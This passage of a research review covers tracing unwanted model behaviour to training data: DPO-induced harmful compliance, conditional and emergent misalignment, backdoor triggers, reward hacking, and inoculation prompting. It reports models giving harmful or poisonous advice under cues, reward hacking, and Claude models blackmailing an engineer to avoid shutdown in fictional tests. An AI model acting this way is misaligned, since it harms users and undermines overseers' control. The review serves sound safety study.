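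Later training stages can also introduce cues. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, traced one to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more probable relative to the rejected one.

After SFT, OLMo 2 7B, another open model from Ai2, refused certain harmful requests whether or not they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when they included such an instruction, so a safety test made up only of plain requests would have missed the problem. The measurements used 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

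To find the cause, the researchers expressed both the change in behaviour and the training examples as directions in the model's activations. They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the pre-DPO model and subtracted its average activations on the refusal from those on the compliant response. They averaged these differences to get a probe. They then subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted response in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe.

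The highest-ranked pairs mostly had harmful prompts with detailed instructions about tone and format. The accepted response complied, and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had generated the responses with 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the accepted one according to a rubric, so GPT-4o had apparently rated following the instructions above refusing.

Goodfire confirmed the link by editing the data and repeating DPO from the same starting point. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Removing all pairs that involved the four most implicated source models reduced harmful responses by 84%, although each ranking method gave a different four. Both removing pairs and swapping labels slightly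 increased refusals of harmless requests.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time. A method based on training gradients cost about $320, and a language-model judge about $500. The probe also worked best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods worked better when they removed the smallest number they tried. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find 150 suitable prompts, the researchers generated 8,000. For each one, they sampled 100 responses with format instructions and 100 without from each of the two versions of the model. That comes to 3.2 million responses, which another model had to score.

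The probe also can't be used until someone has noticed the behaviour. The researchers tried to get around this by comparing arbitrary test prompts with arbitrary training pairs and grouping the similar ones. Some groups showed a general rise in harmful compliance, but Goodfire does not claim that the method would have rediscovered the role of format instructions. In one group, the matching training pairs favoured refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned.

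### Predicting changes before training

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which summarises the paper *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), describes a way to look for problems before DPO begins. The researchers pass the preference data through the model and record which concepts its activations represent on each example. They use these concepts to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

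The method found changes that nobody had a test for. In Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train later OLMo models, it found that training would increase flattery. A general flattery test showed almost no change. The trained model did flatter users more, but only when they wrote profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Another group of examples rewarded the model for writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

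To check the method against a known answer, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training responses. After ordinary DPO, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. The method found the planted examples, and the researchers could remove their effect. They had less success with problems they had not planted. Their interventions only partly reduced the invented web links that DPO had encouraged, and did not fully remove the flattery about physics.

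OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff identified the cause only after GPT-5.4, when they compared users' settings. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

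OpenAI then compared RL outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for outputs that mentioned them. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Some of the outputs also went into later SFT data, which probably spread the habit further. The Nerdy prompt made the habit more frequent, but the habit also appeared without it, so a test under the default prompt could have detected it too, though at a much lower rate.

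### What changes inside the model

Comparing a model's internals before and after training can show where it has stored new behaviour. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a network that breaks both models' activations down into a shared dictionary of components called latents. Each latent has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base direction is close to zero, the latent seems to belong to the chat model alone.

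An earlier kind of crosscoder often mislabelled latents as chat-only, because its training penalised the length of every direction and could shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model used the concept. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active at once, and found far fewer mislabelled latents. Many of the remaining chat-only latents had a clear meaning. One was active when users asked about the model's own experiences, another when they asked for harmful instructions, and another when they said something false.

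About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran the later layers of the chat model on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at the template tokens. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact chat model. Over the first few tokens of a response, this brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents to the base model's activations, which closed about 50% of the gap between the two models. Much of what chat training adds therefore passes through the template tokens, at least in this small model and the one middle layer they examined.

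This fits the evidence that refusals weaken without the template, but it does not prove that the latents respond to the template. The template tokens come after the user's message, so they are a convenient place for the model to summarise the request. The latent for harmful instructions may be active there because the request is harmful. Without the template, the model might form the same summary on another token, or not form one at all. A crosscoder cannot distinguish these possibilities. Testing them would require removing the template and checking whether the latent still becomes active. A crosscoder also cannot tell a new latent from an old one that chat training has made active in new places.

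### When removing the data does not remove the behaviour

Removing the training examples linked to a behaviour does not always work as well as in the repairs above. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee used SURF and other methods to pick seven behaviours that appeared in OLMo 3 after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by apparent influence on each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. With almost every behaviour and ranking method, this worked no better than removing random examples, though refusal was the main exception.

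Only about 0.2% of examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of responses with bold text. The behaviours appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems, although some were weaker and refusal did not increase.

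The ranking methods did have some use. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Ranking method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
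| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge did best here, though the probe did best in the largest test on OLMo 2. A judge can easily recognise bad financial advice, but may have more trouble with a subtle combination of harm and format.

Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of the seven behaviours before SFT, as part of a general assistant character, so almost any chat data would bring them out. As evidence, they started the pre-SFT model's response with "Okay," to make it act more like an assistant. This alone closed the gap for most behaviours but had no effect on refusal, the one behaviour they could filter out. A developer can run this quick check before retraining. The check isn't fully reliable, because validating feelings also seemed to be partly new, yet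 filtering failed to remove it. The experiments used a small sample of the SFT data and updated only a limited set of added weights, so full training might give different results.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes replacing responses instead of deleting examples. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It rarely did either when trained on the responses from OLMo's data.

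They then looked for the prompts responsible for the difference. Doubts about the date disappeared when they used OLMo's responses on the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date, and Gemini's on all the others. Dropping those 734 prompts altogether, however, had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar, with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that when the obvious examples are gone, related behaviour in the remaining ones has the same effect.

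A replacement response gives the model an example of what to do in that situation, while deletion gives it none. This could explain why swapping labels worked better than removing pairs in OLMo 2, and why adding questions about real inventions helped Tülu 3. Deletion did work for the phrase about hoping that an answer is correct, which Tülu 3 had learned only from SFT. Deletion is more likely to fail when the model can also infer the habit from other examples or from pre-training.

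### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the access they require. An outside evaluator can usually run only SURF, which will find failures but not establish their cause.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Prompts and responses | 27,000 to 81,000 candidates per behaviour, with three model calls each | None without further tests |
| TURF | A faulty response and the full SFT data | Describing every training example once | Correlation |
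| Probe-based attribution | Preference data, and weights before and after training | About $30 for the ranking, plus building the probe | Correlation, until retraining confirms it |
| Predictive data debugging | Preference data and weights before training | Processing and interpreting the dataset | A prediction that training can test |
| Replacing responses | Base weights, prompts and responses from two sources | One training run per comparison | Direct, for the group of examples replaced |
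| Crosscoder | Weights of both models | Training the crosscoder | Locates the change in the model but not in the data |

Retraining is the most convincing test of a suspected cause, but it requires the original data, an intermediate checkpoint and the training recipe. Ai2 (2026) quotes a Goodfire researcher who says that with all of these available for Olmo, the team could change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints instead of guessing. Developers of closed models have the same access to their own systems. They can start with a small retraining run on the suspect examples, provided that the unaltered data reproduce the failure at that scale. Otherwise, the absence of the failure after an edit is not evidence that the edit removed its cause.

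## Misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data

A developer who finds harmful examples in the training data may not be able to delete them and retrain the whole model. Mixing in good examples, or training on them afterward, is cheaper. But either remedy can produce a model that passes the usual safety tests and still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

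### Emergent and conditional misalignment

In the original case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in smaller open models by training them on datasets of bad advice. The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A language-model judge scores the answers, and only coherent answers can count as misaligned.

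How often a model misbehaves depends on the prompt. When Betley and colleagues changed their questions to evoke a coding context, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned rose from 20% to 65%. In the more extreme case, called conditional misalignment, the model misbehaves only when the prompt shares features with the bad training data.

### Mixing bad examples with good ones

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues first used recipes to test dilution. They generated poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. No safe recipe contained fish, so the presence of fish perfectly predicted whether a recipe was poisonous.

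The researchers asked the eight standard questions and a sea-related version of each. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user wanted historical guests for a seafood dinner, though none of these users asked for a recipe. With 100 answers per question, each percentage represents only a handful of bad answers, but sea-related questions produced more misconduct in both models and at every mixture. The difference was less clear in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on several standard questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

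In the second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so the good and bad examples differed in both subject and format. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. The researchers trained at least three copies of each model on each mixture.

On the standard questions, misconduct stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3% at 90% insecure code, and still 22.3% and 31.2% at 20%. Some misconduct remained even at 5% insecure code.

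Other coding cues also triggered the misconduct, including a half-finished web application and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a weaker effect on GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both when trained on insecure code and when trained on bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which many ordinary users might make.

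The average rate of misconduct under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but the rates for individual questions did not always do the same. On some questions, misconduct peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it appeared suddenly above a certain share. One question with an irregular pattern asked what the model would do with a single wish. The researchers tested whether the pattern was due to chance by training six copies at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. The confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Removing some of the bad data could therefore make a model's answers to a particular question worse.

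### Training on good examples afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned (about ten in 2,400, concentrated on two of the eight questions), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some misconduct also remained in GPT-4.1 after 10,000 conversations and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000.

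The odds ratios in the last column suggest that the two remedies work differently. Each ratio is the odds of a misaligned answer with a coding cue divided by the odds without one.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned without a coding cue | Misaligned with a coding cue | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 7 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | At least 71 |
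| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | 0.04% to 0.1% | 0.41% | 4 to 10 |

Later training seems to have reduced misconduct by a similar factor in both contexts, while mixing made the model distinguish much more sharply between them. This makes sense because a model that must predict insecure code in one format and good advice in another does better if it tells the formats apart, while a model trained only on insecure code gains nothing by doing so. The comparison is rough, since Betley and colleagues used different coding prompts for the first row, and the last row depends on very few bad answers.

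A similar sharpening occurs with deliberate backdoors. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to misbehave after a trigger. Without further precautions, much of the misconduct spread to other system prompts. The paper's measure of confinement to the trigger averaged 19.9, and was 8.2 when the trigger was a string of numbers. Adding a term to the training objective to preserve the model's default persona raised this measure to between 56.6 and 65.4. Misconduct with the trigger present barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.7%. A developer who protects a model's normal behaviour this way while training on data with unnoticed bad examples could produce a model that looks safer but is just as harmful when the cue appears.

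Other experiments give a more favourable picture of later training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made models misaligned with bad examples from one subject and one kind of task, such as medical advice, and then trained them on good examples. Good examples from almost any subject and task reduced misconduct to nearly zero on 240 prompts from 29 subject areas. But the prompts were broad by design, and a broad test can miss misconduct that appears only when a prompt closely resembles the bad data.

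The experiments on mixing and later training were limited to small-scale SFT, with no RL. Each set of bad examples also had an obvious cue that the researchers already knew, whereas accidental bad examples in a real dataset may share a weaker cue or none. The results also vary by model. In a related experiment with a training-only prompt, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 from Qwen3-32B under harmless cues. The measured rates are also uncertain because they depend on the few questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

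### Safety training that did not reach agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a more realistic case, in which models learned reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader) during RL and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave the models safety training using RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misconduct on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original misconduct remained on some evaluations in which the model acted as an agent.

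This gap has two possible explanations. Agentic tasks may act as a cue because they resemble the coding tasks in which the models learned to cheat. Or the misconduct may have been general at first, and chat training may have corrected it only in chats. The evaluations do not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training, rather than encouragement from other parts of training. At the time, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. When given tools and a dramatic scenario, the models seem to have acted as their pre-training data suggested an AI in such a story would. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet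 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The first remedy was to train on similar scenarios, in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The table shows misconduct rates on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misconduct on the tests |
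|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that reason more about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these scenarios and responses | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

On the original tests, the advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. It resembled the tests much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without tools. On a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct, while training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have missed this difference.

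The advice had to be good as well as different from the tests. Another Claude model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's values. When the researchers left out this step, misconduct on the tests was 19%, barely lower than with no added data.

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's values also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In RL, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the agentic tests improved somewhat faster.

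Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the cause.

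### Identical questions with different tags

In these cases, training left misconduct in contexts it did not cover. Training in one context can also worsen behaviour in another, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built a model from two artificial policies, each a fixed way of responding to prompts. Both policies received the same multiple-choice science questions, with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the top. The Alice policy answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and the Bob policy does the reverse. Each policy begins its response with its name, so the researchers could see which one was active.

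They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 examples, half from each policy, until it responded as Alice or Bob about equally often. They then used RL to reward correct answers to questions with tag A. The model learned to respond as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A and fell from 40% to zero under tag B. RL on tag B instead had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions, since its accuracy on the same questions under tag A was close to the original Gemma's 65%.

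The paper explains the result with a weighted mixture of policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and w_i the probability of using policy i. Suppose that RL changes only these weights, each of which depends on an adjustable score η_i through the usual softmax formula. If r_i is the average reward of policy i in training and r̄ the average over the whole mixture, then gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

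dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − r̄)

If Alice is right 60% of the time under tag A, Bob always refuses, and each has a weight of 0.5, then r̄ is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Eventually Alice's weight approaches 1, and accuracy reaches 60% under tag A and 0% under tag B. Preliminary runs with random sampling matched this prediction, with accuracy under tag A rising from 30% to 60%. The main results started higher, at 40%, because the researchers always took the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small differences between the weights.

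In another version, the tags were years from 2024 to 2027, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. RL on questions marked 2025 made the model answer those, and further RL on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. If a real model behaved like this, each update on recent data would seem to fix the problem, but it would return with the next year's tasks.

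Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as existence proofs, which show that successful training can make a model worse elsewhere but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The main reason is that the researchers chose the policies and included none that answered under both tags. A third policy, Carol, that did so would earn the same reward as Alice under tag A, so RL would eliminate Bob, but the reward would not distinguish Alice from Carol. The paper proves that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight extends its lead. An ordinary model probably starts with much more weight on answering a question whatever its tag, so RL on tag A would usually favour Carol. How often the failure occurs therefore depends on the starting weights, which the researchers set by hand.

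The artificial tags are another reason for caution, although the effect also appeared when two different question datasets replaced the tags, and in models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers had difficulty combining several of these more realistic features in one experiment. To estimate how common the failure is, someone would have to examine many ordinary training runs and count how often behaviour became worse outside the training contexts.

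### Building an evaluation set from the training data

An evaluator with access to the training data can start by listing, for each dataset, the output formats, subjects, kinds of task, system prompts, and phrases that are much more common there than in the other datasets. Default text, such as the system prompt in Qwen 2.5's chat template, is easy to overlook and may accompany every fine-tuning example.

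Training data that looks harmless can also cause this kind of misconduct. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on appropriate advice about choosing farm animals by sex. The models then often gave sexist answers to similarly structured questions about people. The rate of misaligned answers to these questions rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, while the rate on the eight standard questions never exceeded 2%. Training on advice to preserve and share research data had a similar effect on answers to questions about users' private data.

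The researchers wrote the test questions to match the training examples closely. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They also found a weaker version of the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset. One Dolly example asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre, and a matching test question asks which groups of job applicants to avoid. An evaluator can write such questions by keeping a training prompt's structure but changing the setting to one where the same kind of answer would be wrong.

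The next step is to choose base questions that leave room for misconduct. A request for advice about a risky investment allows a harmful but coherent answer, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics hardly does. Askin and colleagues found more misaligned answers to prompts that a judge had rated as leaving more room for misconduct. They also found that misconduct spread more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. If a model learned from bad medical tutoring, for instance, asking it to teach finance may reveal more misconduct than asking it to summarise medical texts.

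The evaluator then writes several versions of each base question. For a model trained partly on insecure code, they might look like this:

| Shared with the bad data | Version of the question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How can I make money quickly? |
| Output format | The same question, with an instruction to answer as a Python string |
| Layout | The same question as a comment in a half-finished web application |
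| Subject | How can I make money quickly as a programmer? |
| Wording | The same question with a phrase that is common in the coding prompts |
| Several features | The programmer's question in the web application, with the answer as a Python string |
| Nothing, but equally unusual | The same question, with an instruction to answer as a row of a table |

The last version shows whether any odd format causes trouble. If it does, the problem may have little to do with the coding data.

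A model's activations may help an evaluator choose among thousands of possible test prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that when training and test prompts produced more similar activations, fine-tuning also tended to change those activations in more similar ways. An evaluator could therefore start with prompts whose activations are close to those of the suspect data. Because the relationship is only a correlation, it doesn't justify skipping the other prompts.

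The evaluator should run every version of the prompt on a copy of the model trained on matching harmless data, such as secure code in the same format, in addition to the usual before-and-after control. Domingues and colleagues recommend such controls, along with separate measures of capability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. They also score eight kinds of misconduct separately, since models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

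At the 0.41% rate of bad answers that remained in GPT-4o after later training, an evaluator would need to sample about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The evaluator should also report results for each question and cue, not only the overall average.

If the test finds misconduct, the developer may want to train on the prompts that revealed it. In Bakman and colleagues' experiment on privacy, as few as 50 good examples from the affected context brought misconduct down to its original level, while up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. But the developer should leave some formats, subjects and phrases out of the corrective training to test whether the repair carries over to them. For example, a developer that trains on Python strings can test the repair on the web application.

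## Training-only prompts that confine an unwanted habit

Mixing good examples into bad data can accidentally confine a model's misconduct to certain prompts. Inoculation prompting deliberately uses this kind of context dependence. When training data contain an unwanted trait, the developer adds a prompt that asks for or permits the trait, trains the model on the data with that prompt, and removes the prompt at deployment. Ideally, the model then shows the trait only when the prompt is present and keeps everything else it learned.

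### From training data to test

Two groups developed the method at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the request in the system prompt. In another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mostly put it in the user's message, because early tests suggested that this harmed the model's abilities less.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) gives a four-step example in which French is the wanted trait and playfulness is the unwanted one.

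1. They asked a model to answer about 10,000 ordinary instructions in a French and playful way. About three quarters of the answers were actually in French.
2. They removed that request and put an inoculation prompt in its place. One training example reads "Give a playful response to the following message:", followed by a question about criticisms of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The answer, in French, compares the criticisms to little puzzles that never quite fit together. The prompt asks for playfulness but does not mention French.
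3. They fine-tuned a model on these examples in the usual way.
4. They tested it on new instructions that began "Give a response to the following message:" and scored the answers for both traits.

The ideal result would be answers in sober French. In this experiment, however, the model lost much of its French along with the playfulness.

### Results in fine-tuning and RL

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English and still often used capitals, though less than a model trained without the prompt. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code when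 asked for code, so the prompt limited the spread of the misconduct but did not remove the original flaw.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on flattery, toxic replies, a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and code written only to pass a visible test. In the coding experiment, every training solution cheated in this way, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the base model Qwen2-7B wrote more correct solutions after training than before. The method also did better than "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which adds a safety prompt only at deployment. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

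The researchers suggest trying several prompts on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four settings, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour a prompt produced in this test and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

In RL, the prompt is present both when the model generates its outputs and when the algorithm reinforces them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes one such prompt, which says the training run is meant to find flaws in the environments and adds, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method in a production RL setting. According to *Conditional misalignment*, it reduced the broad misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa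 and Holmes, 2026) cites Anthropic's risk reports, according to which the company applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 where training carried a high risk, and to Claude Mythos Preview as a backup measure.

### Less pressure to learn, or dependence on the prompt

Tan and colleagues think that an inoculation prompt works because it makes the trait unsurprising. If the prompt alone makes the model playful, training on playful examples does little to make it playful in general. French remains surprising, so the model learns to use it in all contexts.

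The other explanation is conditionalization, in which the model ties what it learned to a pattern present in training. A fixed inoculation prompt appears in every training example, as a chat template does, so the model may come to depend on it for both French and playfulness. If so, the prompt's meaning would have little effect.

A formula from Wichers and colleagues can express both explanations:

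change in a trait = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

The change is measured under the neutral prompt used for testing, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the training prompt to the neutral one. Suppose the untrained model scores 20 out of 100 for playfulness under the neutral prompt and 80 when asked to be playful, while the training data score 85. For French, suppose the model scores 0 under either prompt and the data score 75. These invented figures give the following results.

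| Prompt in training | k | Playfulness after training | French after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for playfulness | 0.8 | 24 | 60 |
| Asks for playfulness | 0.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| Irrelevant | 0.8 | 72 | 60 |
| Irrelevant | 0.1 | 26.5 | 7.5 |

If most of the learning carries over, only the relevant prompt prevents playfulness, and the model still responds in French. If little carries over, any fixed prompt suppresses both traits. A researcher who tested only the relevant prompt and measured only playfulness would see almost the same success in both cases.

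Several results favour the first explanation. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini and found it consistently close to 1. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention flawed code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, although a similar prompt for Alice, an assistant who used capitals, had a weaker effect.

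The formula also predicts one way to lose a wanted trait without any conditionalization. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the data were both empathetic, which was wanted, and playful, which was not. A prompt asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt already produced some of the empathy that the data were meant to teach. The method worked well when the wanted trait was playfulness and the unwanted one was brevity.

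Neither explanation easily accounts for the coding experiment with Qwen2-7B. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained model cheat, so the cheating in the data should have remained surprising, yet the prompts worked. Irrelevant prompts did much worse, so the result cannot be explained by the model depending on whatever fixed prompt it was trained with. Riché and Warncke suggest a combination of the two explanations. The model quickly learns to associate specifically the unwanted trait with a relevant prompt, and training then puts less pressure on it to learn the trait in general.

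### A replication in seven setups

Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers. Besides the usual inoculation prompts, they tried irrelevant ones, such as a statement that the model is a perfume designer in New York, and large sets of rephrased inoculation prompts. The table gives their ratings of the evidence for three effects.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation prompt suppresses the wanted trait too | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
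|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, sometimes the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
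| Toxic but persuasive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In a few experiments, an irrelevant prompt suppressed the unwanted trait as effectively as an inoculation prompt did. Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt also showed much less emergent misalignment when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" instead. Someone who compared only these two results might mistake the effect of changing the prompt for the effect of a treatment.

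Rephrasing should weaken any dependence on exact wording. A model trained with thousands of versions of the request for playfulness recovered most of its French and became only slightly more playful. For two other pairs of styles, rephrasing restored the wanted trait without the unwanted one, but in most of the other setups both returned. On insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in misalignment.

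The formula suggests a possible reason. If rephrasing raises k, the unwanted trait stays low only when the prompt already produces nearly as much of it as the data contain. For example, if the request for playfulness had raised the untrained model's score only to 40, raising k from 0.1 to 0.8 would have increased playfulness after training from 24.5 to 56. But Riché and Warncke could not tell how much of the effect came from reducing conditionalization and how much from making the inoculation less effective.

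The replication has important limits. Each data point comes from one training run, the models were relatively weak, and all the training was SFT. In the medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking setups, the "wanted" trait was the narrow flaw in the data and the unwanted trait was the broad misalignment that follows from it, so a treatment that suppresses the first would probably suppress the second too. When the researchers added citing sources to the medical data as a separate wanted trait, inoculation increased citations, perhaps because misalignment interferes with them. The persuasive replies setup also differed from the original because the untrained model was already more persuasive than the training data.

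Some prompts in the replication asked for exactly the behavior in the training data, such as harmful medical advice. A model that follows such a prompt has almost nothing left to learn, so the prompt may keep it from learning anything from the data, rather than just the unwanted habit. The only inoculation prompt that worked on insecure code was of this kind.

Riché and Warncke think that when the method works well, most of its effect is specific to the unwanted trait, but part of it comes from conditionalization, and that part varies between setups.

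### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

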